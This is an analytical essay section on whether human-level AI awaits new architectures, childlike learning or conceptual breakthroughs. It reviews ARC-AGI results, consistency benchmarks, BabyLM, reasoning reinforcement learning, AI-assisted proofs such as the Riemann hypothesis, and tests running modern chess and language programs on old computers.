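For several years the ARC puzzles were the best evidence that larger networks were missing something. Large language models did very badly on them, and the winner of a 2020 contest got about 20%. Then OpenAI trained a model called o3 to reason at length before answering. In December 2024 it got nearly 76% right with limited computing power and passed the 85% human benchmark with much more, according to Data Phoenix. ARC Prize has since released two harder versions of the test.

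| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20%, in the 2020 contest | over 85%, OpenAI's o3, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 4%, o3 | 91.25%, contest winner, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.51%, best model at launch | 100% with reasoning kept between moves, 81.2% in the standard test |

When ARC-AGI-2 launched, The Decoder reported that o3 scored 4% and people averaged 60%. By December 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025), the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, and a system that repeatedly corrected a model's attempts had reached 54%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the next contest, up from the previous winner's 24.03%. The rows in the table compare different kinds of entrant and partly different puzzles, so they show the pace of progress only roughly.

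ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers two leading models of May 2026, which both scored below 0.5%.

Limited memory accounted for much of the models' difficulty. The standard test lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same effect that September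 with a stronger model, which scored at most 62.7% in the standard test and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning.

A defender of cognitive architecture could fairly cite this as support, because working memory is part of how a mind is organised and adding it made a large difference. But the addition was simple, engineers made it within months, and it worked only with a capable model. With this memory, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected machines to need more exploration than people even when they solved a game.

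It is still debatable whether the models had really learned to cope with novelty. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous contest, argued that models could reason well only where their training had covered the relevant knowledge, and that this created new ways for benchmarks to leak into training. That explanation is less convincing for hidden games whose rules a player must discover, though developers could still practise on the public ones. ARC Prize does not consider Astra's result proof of human-level AI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite endings. Faisal reports that the foundation's next version will test whether models can invent new ideas.

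### Code tools and proof checkers

Many of the best ARC results came from models that wrote programs, which some people see as vindicating the hybrid designs Marcus had recommended. The Decoder describes a leading system that has a model write code for each puzzle, then runs the code and corrects its errors. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules of each game as a program, check its predictions against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised the public-set score to about 99% in July 2026 without changing the models' parameters, compared with 13.33% for GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

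Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a symbolic program that solves some ARC puzzles without a neural network, by searching for short rules that explain each puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 set for $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that had won the previous contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, well above either one's score alone. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. The 2026 winners far exceeded both scores, and most of their rivals relied on large models.

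*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such entry, in which copies of an open language model wrote and tested programs for the grid puzzles and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules for the games. The entry scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the two public leaderboards. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices rather than any single component.

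The history of these tools fits the hybrid argument less well than the scores do. Writing programs lifted models to 99% on the public games in July, but Astra came as close to a perfect score on hidden games in September without being able to run code. It did keep notes in its own compact notation, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a place to run programs, but reported those results separately because the people in its comparison had no such help.

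Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024 DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A year later, models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary English and no checker. Proof checkers remain useful because they can reject a wrong proof however convincing it looks and provide reliable feedback during training.

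Marcus was right that neural networks often do better with symbolic tools, as AlphaGo's search had already shown. But Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about the mind, and using a calculator doesn't give a person a different kind of mind. Programming languages and proof checkers existed decades before any model could use them well, but AI still lacked something that could decide which program to write or which proof step to try. Developers obtained that by training.

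### Easy questions asked many times

The best evidence that AI models still lack something comes from questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 of them, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with the same task but different details. To pass a family, a model had to answer all four versions correctly on four tries each.

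The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. Each could answer at least one question in every family. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family, it usually had trouble with exactly one version and solved the other three on every try. This pattern resembles the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn said a mind should not have. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the usual solution to a riddle whose main condition had changed.

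Small error rates compound quickly under such a test. A model that is right 97.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra had that single-try score but passed 92.4% of families, because most of its errors fell on a few questions that it missed repeatedly. Other models were often inconsistent on the same question.

It is less clear that people would do better. On the 136 original questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time without tools. If their mistakes were independent too, a person with that accuracy would get four questions right in a single pass only 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not give people the other versions or ask anyone to repeat a question, so the real figure is unknown. The way questions were selected also put the models at a disadvantage. At least one model from earlier in 2026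 had to get each question wrong, and the final set kept only families whose original question at least three of four people had answered correctly.

The models' errors are more revealing than their failure rate. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98.3% of the mathematical and rule-following families, and models almost always got logical deduction right, though people found it hardest. The classical critics had expected networks to struggle with rules and logic. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions, and partly hidden objects were a recurring problem. These errors seem to fit Lake and colleagues' view better than Fodor and Pylyshyn's, since the early knowledge that Lake and colleagues wanted to build in begins with objects.

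Moravec might have recognised the pattern too, since he told Hanson that AI's founders had skimmed off "the conscious surface of human thought", and that most human intelligence was unconscious and needed a great deal of computing. But when Gemini 4 Carbon used more computing to reason for longer before answering, the share of vision families it passed rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, while the share of mathematical families rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. Better training has helped vision more. GPT-6 Astra passed 73.9% of the vision families and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 90.2%, so fixing the weakness may not require a new architecture.

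### Learning from fewer words

Children also learn language from far less text than models do. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest for small language models, estimate that a child hears at most about 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, about 110,000 times as many. If a network needs that much more text to reach a similar ability, the human brain probably has something useful that the network lacks.

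The BabyLM contest tests how much of the gap in training data between language models and children is necessary. Entrants may train their models on no more than 100 million words, including children's books and transcribed speech to children, and the organisers test the models on grammar and other language tasks. One common test gives a model two nearly identical sentences and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. The winner of the first contest, in 2023, was a modified transformer that outscored some models trained on trillions of words. It went over the same text many times during training, so its total exposure to language was greater than a child's, even though the amount of distinct text was similar.

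The methods that most resembled how children learn did not win. Many entrants in 2023 trained their models on easy text before hard text, with little success, and in 2024 no entry in the section that combined pictures with text beat the organisers' own models. Entries that used more training compute generally did better in 2024, even though all had the same limit on training words. More computing power can therefore make up for some missing data, which supports Moravec's view more than Duch's.

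In a closer imitation of childhood learning, Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with about 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned to match words such as "ball" with pictures, and it picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had no built-in knowledge of objects or of what speakers intend. Two-year-olds know far more than this, but some theorists had thought that learning even this much required special built-in mechanisms.

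Similar savings are possible with ARC. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a later 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2.

None of these small models can hold a useful conversation, write software or explain a point of law. Those abilities still depend on far more text than anyone could read, so human and machine learning do differ. Part of the difference comes from evolution, which shapes a child's brain before the child hears a word. A trained large model can pick up a new task quickly, as Astra did in games it had never seen, although permanently retaining what it learns is a separate problem.

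Machines' need for extra data delays human-level AI only if developers cannot obtain and process that data. Developers had trillions of words of text and enough computers to process them, so they did not have to discover how children learn from so few. There is no comparable stock of examples for teaching a robot to repair old plumbing, so how soon machines match people at such work could still depend on finding a more childlike way of learning.

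## Does human-level AI await conceptual breakthroughs?

Some critics have expected AI to need a conceptual breakthrough, a new idea about how intelligence works that nobody could reach by enlarging existing methods. This version of the objection is the hardest to test because no one can describe such an idea before someone has it, whereas critics who think AI lacks the right architecture, or a child's ability to learn from few words, can describe what is missing. It is also the greatest threat to forecasting, because it implies that nobody can use trends in hardware or anything else to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

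### McCarthy, Deutsch and Lanier

McCarthy thought that programs had only the abilities their designers understood well enough to write down. If a computer needed far more calculation than a person to do a task equally well, he concluded that its designers had not understood how to do the task efficiently. Deep Blue, for example, made up for a missing mechanism by doing millions of times as much calculation as a human player. McCarthy compared holding contests between chess programs to geneticists racing fruit flies instead of studying heredity.

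In 2007 McCarthy listed several things that programs still did badly. Common sense was the area furthest from human level, although researchers had worked on it since the 1950s, and he thought it needed more new ideas. Go programs had what he called a "scandalous weakness", because nobody had designed them to divide the board into regions, analyse each one, and then work out how the regions interact. Programs also did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Some researchers studied people and others studied the problems that intelligence has to solve, but both groups seemed to him to be progressing slowly.

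Moravec told Hanson that AI researchers had gone without faster computers mainly for lack of money, but partly because McCarthy and others did not think faster machines were needed and taught their students the same. If McCarthy was wrong, the belief that only ideas were missing may have delayed AI.

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, was sure that AI was possible. In *Creative blocks* (2012), he reasoned that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object to any desired accuracy, and that a brain is a physical object. But he saw no progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think about anything a person can. In an extract posted by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he wrote that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been.

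Deutsch argued that for an ordinary program, such as one that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, programmers can list the correct output for every input. They cannot do this for a program that creates new explanations of dark matter, because any explanation they listed would already exist. He concluded that programmers would first have to know how people create explanations, which nobody knows. Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* noted that he expected philosophers to help.

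Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that people guess theories and then test them, rather than deriving them from evidence. In 2012 he wrote that he had seen thousands of calendars with years beginning in 19, yet was not surprised when 2000 arrived, because he had an explanation of how calendars work. A program that only extended past observations would have predicted another year beginning in 19. He thought a single idea might be enough to build an AGI, since the DNA of humans and chimpanzees differs so little, but that it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that future AGIs should have the same freedom to guess theories that people have.

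The argument has a gap, because programmers do not need a list of acceptable answers if they can check any answer they are given. Nobody can write down an unknown proof in advance, but the proof assistant Lean can check whether a proposed proof is valid. Training can therefore reward answers that no programmer could have produced. The argument is stronger for dark matter, because no automatic check can distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

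Lanier's complaint was about the pace of ideas. In his postscript of 2000, he described science as long quiet periods broken by explosions, such as physics around 1900 and biology a century later. He accused Kurzweil of choosing milestones that fit a curve. Someone could draw an equally convincing curve from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions, showing the end of space exploration. Dinosaurs also grew larger in a kind of arms race, Lanier added, and an optimistic dinosaur might have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon. These examples show that a trend can stop, but not that the growth of computing must stop mattering before machines reach human level.

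### A missing idea and its date

These critics tend to claim that an idea is missing, that nobody can predict when someone will have it, and that more computing power will not help anyone find it. A person can believe any one of these claims and reject the others.

We can roughly forecast even random events if we know how often they happen, so the need for new ideas does not by itself make the date of human-level AI unpredictable, as McCarthy concluded it did. Suppose that one idea is missing and that such ideas arrive at random, about once every five years. The chance of waiting longer than *t* years is then e^(−*t*/5). There is a 50% chance that the idea arrives within about three and a half years, a 10% chance that it arrives within about six months, and a 10% chance that it takes more than about eleven and a half years. If five ideas are missing, as in McCarthy's joke about two Newtons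 and three Einsteins, the average wait is 25 years, with a standard deviation of about 11.

Nobody knows how many ideas are missing or how often they arrive, so McCarthy was right that a precise date would be guesswork. But if nobody can date the breakthrough, critics have no grounds for saying it is far away, since it could also come soon.

Faster computers may also speed up the discovery of ideas, either by helping people find them or by finding them themselves. If so, the growth of computing power can help predict when human-level AI will arrive, even if a necessary idea is still missing. The critics' most damaging claim against a hardware-driven forecast is therefore that more computing power does not help find such ideas.

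### What researchers expected in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers still think current AI lacks something needed for human-level intelligence. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

Several leading researchers have described what they think current AI lacks. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, advised researchers in 2025 not to work on language models if they wanted to build human-level AI. He thinks a machine must learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video, and use that knowledge to plan. He left Meta around the end of that year to start a company based on this approach. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in September 2025 that language models imitate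 what people say but have no real goals and do not learn from the results of their actions.

That November, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, said the age of scaling had given way to a new age of research. He thought models generalised much worse than people and that making them a hundred times larger would not fix everything. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December that developers should push scaling as far as it would go because it might be enough, though he expected to need one or two more breakthroughs.

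Of these four, Sutskever had changed his position most clearly. In 2023 he disputed the claim that a model trained to predict text could not surpass people. LeCun and Sutton had been making much the same criticisms for years. All these statements came before the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

Unlike McCarthy, Hassabis and Sutskever also give dates. Hassabis has put AGI within about 5 to 10 years, and Sutskever expected a machine that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. So both accept that an idea is missing but still think forecasting is possible. Both also see a use for scale, and Sutskever wants the new age of research to have very large computers.

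Some mathematicians and scientists took a similar view in early 2026. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, co-founded the Foundation for Science and AI Research, which also involves Sutton. According to Anthropic (2026), the foundation argues that AI needs a better scientific understanding, not just more computing. That March, Tao and Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, agreed that research at the frontier of mathematics still depended on human judgement and creativity, according to OpenAI's (2026) summary of their conversation.

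The AAAI result is hard to interpret because respondents had to decide what counted as scaling up a current approach. By the time the survey appeared, people could reasonably disagree about whether the most important advance in AI counted.

### Learning to reason by trial and error

That advance was reinforcement learning on reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. AlphaGo had improved its play this way. To apply it to reasoning, developers start with a model trained on text and give it problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out its reasoning before answering each one.

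OpenAI announced its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe the following January. DeepSeek's model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward *r*. Training then compares every attempt with the rest of its group:

score = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

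Suppose the model makes 16 attempts. The 4 correct ones earn 1 and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The computer adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, without anyone showing the model a good way to reason.

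This training raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt at the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, from 15.6% to 71%. The model also began to write longer chains of reasoning and recheck its steps, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers in the right format.

There is a good case for counting this as scaling. Ronald Williams published the basic reinforcement learning method behind it in 1992. The training also needs a capable model to start from, because if all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepSeek's main model had 671 billion parameters. When the company used similar training on a model with 32 billion, accuracy on the AIME reached only 47%. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that the original models, before this training, eventually solved at least as many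 problems as the trained versions if allowed many attempts at each. This suggests that the training mostly makes a model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

The case for calling it a new method is that simply enlarging models trained to predict text had not produced the same reliability. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia also trained a model for much longer and found that it solved some problems the original never solved in repeated attempts. Developers soon extended the method beyond mathematics. For example, OpenAI trained o3 to reason about when and how to use tools such as web search.

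It was probably a new method that only worked at scale. Nobody had to explain how people reason in order to invent it, so it was not the kind of conceptual breakthrough Deutsch wanted. But it involved more than making text predictors larger, so a respondent to the AAAI survey who doubted that this would be enough was partly right.

### Ideas that computers found

Mathematics is the best place to test whether computing can help find new ideas, because solving a famous problem usually takes at least one new idea, and a computer can check the proof. Open conjectures are the fairest test because nobody knows the answers in advance.

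In May 2026, two months after Tao and Chen's conversation, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, noted that the model had used some highly non-trivial mathematics by people, but thought that no human deserved credit for the solution itself. Most human mathematicians also build on earlier work.

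Developers can also use more computing on a single problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI spent millions of dollars running about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. The company says it started on 1 September, and Axios reported the solution a week later. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been doing closely related work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from them. If it had, the computing made the work faster but did not supply the original direction.

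The local smoothing conjecture is a cleaner case. Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a report for the Chinese site DoNews, explains that Christopher Sogge proposed it in 1991 to describe how waves focus. A wave may become extremely concentrated, but only briefly, so at a typical moment it should be far less concentrated than in the worst case. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, and OpenAI had a version in Lean the next day. The proof relied on an auxiliary equation that the model had constructed for the purpose, a step that mathematicians would ordinarily call an idea.

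The best-known result came a month later. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. One way to state it uses a sum, ψ(X), that adds log *p* for every power of a prime *p* up to X. This sum is close to X, and the hypothesis is equivalent to saying that for some constant C and all X ≥ 2,

|ψ(X) − X| ≤ C √X (log X)²

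Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, in 17 million lines of Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the volunteers who maintain Lean's library of mathematics certify that the proof is correct. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written programs checked the proof. The volunteers look forward to explanations of the "new ideas in this proof".

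Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of where those ideas came from. The proof descends from one that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a related problem, which requires a limit on the number of solutions, N, to an equation. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero repeated M times at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so N × M cannot exceed D, and N is at most D/M.

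Mathematicians check a polynomial for repeated zeros by differentiating it. The Riemann hypothesis concerns whole numbers, which have no obvious equivalent of differentiation. Alpöge had found a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting in the real problem. They replaced repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum up to X, a choice that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

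Quanta Magazine notes that human guidance seems to have mattered more here than in other recent results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the contrast between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt. But one step in Alpöge's timeline was an OpenAI result from 6 October, and he had a proof of a more general hypothesis by 16 November. A discovery by one company's model apparently helped another company's model within six weeks.

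It is not yet clear how deep the new ideas are. Alpöge released no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and one expert told Quanta Magazine that his outline reads "like it was written by an insane person". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's October manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to understand them. A proof can therefore contain an idea that nobody has yet put into words.

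These results are strong evidence that computing helps to find ideas, at least in mathematics. They transfer less easily to the search for a theory of intelligence, because Lean cannot check such a theory. A researcher with a new idea for AI has to build a system and see how well it works, which takes longer and costs more than checking a proof.

### Forecasts of the Riemann proof

Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis also support McCarthy's view that ideas are hard to predict. In August 2026 a research version of Claude improved on a related result about prime numbers, but Anthropic said the model could not resolve the hypothesis itself. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as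 recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many of them do not keep their predictions up to date.

Bettors had put the chance that someone will settle P versus NP, a central problem of computer science, before 2028 at 5%. They then raised it to more than 50% within a week, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

People therefore had little idea when the breakthrough would come, as McCarthy would have expected. But the software bottleneck objection depends on breakthroughs coming late, and this one came years earlier than forecasters expected.

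### Abilities that critics thought were missing

Critics have sometimes named particular abilities they expected to be difficult or to need a new idea. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made the oldest and strongest claim about mathematics in 1989, when he argued that mathematicians have insights no computer program could have. He relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and argued that people can still see that such statements are true. McCarthy replied that people cannot guarantee to solve every problem either. The Riemann proof shows that a program can make great discoveries without the kind of insight Penrose had in mind, though it does not strictly refute him, because it follows Lean's fixed rules.

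LeCun gave a more everyday example in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He said that nobody writes such things down, so even a future "GPT-5000" would not learn this from text. By 2023, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move.

| Ability | Who named it, and when | What had happened by December 2026 | Scale, a new method or both |
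|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, including what a pronoun refers to | McCarthy, 2007; Levesque, 2011 | A model got 90% of Levesque's standard puzzles right in 2019 | Both: training on missing words, with a large network and much text |
| Playing Go well | McCarthy, 2007 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Both: learned judgement combined with search, on many chips |
| Open conversation | McCarthy, 2007, for language outside narrow subjects | Chatbots converse on almost any subject | Both: large models, then training on people's ratings |
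| Original mathematics | Penrose, 1989 | AI proved local smoothing alone, and the Riemann hypothesis with a human guide | Both: reasoning training and a great deal of computing |
| Learning on the job | Sutton, 2025 | Partly: models learn unfamiliar games as they play, if they can keep their earlier reasoning | So far mostly a new method, longer working memory |
| Models of the physical world | LeCun, 2022 | Partly: models answer many physical questions, but still make more mistakes about pictures than about logic | Both, and still incomplete |

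Progress in AI conversation shows how much a new method can contribute. In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-3 models on answers that people had written and on people's ratings of different answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Increasing scale then improved models' conversation further. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time and decide which was human. People chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been told to adopt a persona.

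Understanding the physical world remains the ability most likely to require a new idea. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which follows LeCun's approach, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. In 2025 it could make a robot arm pick up unfamiliar objects and put them elsewhere about 65% to 80% of the time, which is impressive for so little robot data but far below what a small child can do. General-purpose models have improved quickly at understanding pictures, so it is unclear whether LeCun's approach is necessary or just one of several that would work.

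McCarthy may have been most mistaken about reading, because language models learned to handle language by processing enormous amounts of text, without needing to handle language first.

### What would count against the view?

People who believe human-level AI awaits conceptual breakthroughs can explain away almost any success. They can say afterwards that the task never needed insight, or that whatever method succeeded was the missing idea. McCarthy's rule about heavy computation makes the first reply automatic, because under it a machine that matches people by calculating a great deal is further proof that its designers lack understanding. They may lack it, but in that case the lack did not delay the success.

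*But Dumbo could already fly?*, a May 2026 essay, mocks people who explained away the unit distance result this way. Deutsch had complained about relabelling in the opposite direction. In the Oxford Martin School extract, he says people had applied the name "artificial intelligence" to game players, search engines and chatbots until researchers needed a new term, AGI, for the original goal.

The fairest remedy is for critics to say in advance what would change their minds, and Deutsch has done so. In a public conversation with Sam Altman of OpenAI in September 2025, he said he had once thought that only an AGI could hold an open-ended conversation, but that ChatGPT had proved him wrong. Altman asked whether he would accept a future model as an AGI if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it chose the problem, and Deutsch said he would. Hassabis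 has proposed a similar test, in which a model given only the physics of the early twentieth century has to come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The results of 2026 fall short of Deutsch's test, mainly because people still chose most of the problems. One small exception is Claude's August result on prime numbers, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product of the original request. Anthropic also says Claude volunteered to write it up as a paper. OpenAI's October announcement included work on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Yang reports that experts, including a Nobel laureate in physics, are reviewing it. Even if the work is correct, it puts a theory that physicists already use on a firm mathematical footing, whereas Deutsch and Hassabis are asking for a new theory.

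## Could older computers have run today's AI?

If software was the only obstacle to AI, today's programs should be able to do much of what they do now on old computers. McCarthy's belief that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough implies the same. Researchers and hobbyists have tested this by running modern programs on old machines, or on new machines slowed to old speeds.

### Chess on the computers of the 1990s

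Chess gives the clearest answer, because programs have Elo ratings and Deep Blue is a historical comparison. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a blog post from August 2020, Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed solely for chess. But Moravec put the number of chips at 256, and reported that the machine examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on general-purpose computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position. Moravec multiplied the two figures to estimate that Deep Blue was equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at about 3 million MIPS.

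The blog post describes an experiment with Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess program that runs on an ordinary computer and uses no neural network. Stockfish played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and older programs, with a limit on how many positions it could examine. Its rating fell to 2850, equal to Kasparov's, at 68 MIPS, a speed that a 486 processor reached in 1994. This speed is about 1/44,000 of Moravec's figure for Deep Blue.

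A 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, replaced the MIPS estimates with measured speeds of Stockfish on old chips. Stockfish had a rating of 3302 when it examined 17.5 million positions per move, 2977 at about 137,000 positions, and 2802 at about 68,000. By this estimate, a good home computer could have played at Kasparov's level in 1997 rather than 1994. The chess programs that people actually ran on home computers reached that level in about 2006, so better software would have achieved it about nine years earlier.

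These dates are rough. A Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish at 6,200 positions a second. At three minutes a move, the pace of Deep Blue's match with Kasparov, it would examine 1.1 million positions per move. The follow-up itself rated Stockfish at about 3200 with that many positions, which would make 1997 too late. But a user in the forum thread *What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?* ran Stockfish 7 at a similar speed, with 30 seconds a move, and guessed its rating at only 2500 to 2600. Ratings from games between programs also don't match human ratings exactly, and the experiments let Stockfish use more memory than old machines had.

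Deep Blue was a supercomputer, so it may be fairer to ask when a supercomputer could first have beaten Kasparov. Moravec estimated that supercomputers in 1990 could do a billion calculations a second, or about 1,000 MIPS. This is about 15 times what Stockfish needed in the first experiment. It suggests that a supercomputer could have played at champion level by 1990 if someone had adapted Stockfish to run on it.

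Chess therefore supports the critics, with two reservations. First, good software cannot make up for a very slow machine. When the number of positions was halved, Stockfish lost only 14 points at the top of the range but 335 at the bottom. Second, computing power helped to produce Stockfish, even though an old computer can run it. Its developers test their changes by having the program play thousands of fast games, which a programmer with a 486 could not have done.

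### The digit reader of 1989

Neural networks allow a similar test. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. It had 9,760 parameters, and training it on 7,291 small images took three days on a workstation. It then misread 5% of 2,007 new digits.

Karpathy rebuilt this network in 2022. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank similar ones from a later collection. His copy trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop and misclassified 4.1% of the test digits. He then added, one by one, methods that had since become standard, without enlarging the network.

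| Version | Digits misread, out of 2,007 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 | 4.1% |
| With an error measure suited to choosing among ten categories | 87 | 4.4% |
| With a newer method of adjusting the parameters | 72 | 3.6% |
| With training images shifted by up to a pixel, and more training | 43 | 2.2% |
| With simpler units, some of them switched off at random in training | 32 | 1.6% |
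| All of these, with 50,000 training images | 24 | 1.25% |

With the original set of images, the new methods removed about 60% of the errors. They made training take almost four times as long but did not slow down the finished network. LeCun's workstation would have needed about 12 days for training instead of three, so the only obstacle was that researchers did not yet know the methods.

More data helped even without the new methods. When Karpathy trained the old version on 50,000 images, its error rate fell to 2.7%. But the extra data required more computing. He ran through those images 100 times, for 30 times as many image presentations as in 1989, which would have taken the workstation about three months.

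Karpathy soon ran out of easy improvements. Several other inventions brought no substantial gain, and many of the best-known ones matter only in much larger networks. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer. A critic could fairly credit software with removing the first 60% of the errors. But reading digits is a small task, and the same few ideas would not have enabled a network of 9,760 parameters to describe a photograph.

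### Language models on old home computers

Karpathy also wrote llama2.c, a program of about 700 lines that runs small language models. Yeo Kheng Meng, who collects old computers, adapted it to run on the DOS operating system, and Yeo (2025) lists its speed on machines going back to a 486. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes a similar project on a Pentium II computer bought on eBay for £118.88. The table gives speeds in tokens per second.

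| Computer | Memory | 260,000 parameters | 15 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 486, 1990s | 32 MB | 2.1 | – | – |
| Pentium MMX laptop, 1996 | 96 MB | 15 | 0.4 | – |
| Pentium II with Windows 98 | 128 MB | 39 | 1.0 | – |
| Pentium III, 2001 | 512 MB | 80 | 2.4 | – |
| Pentium M laptop, 2004 | 2 GB | 332 | 12 | 1.7 |

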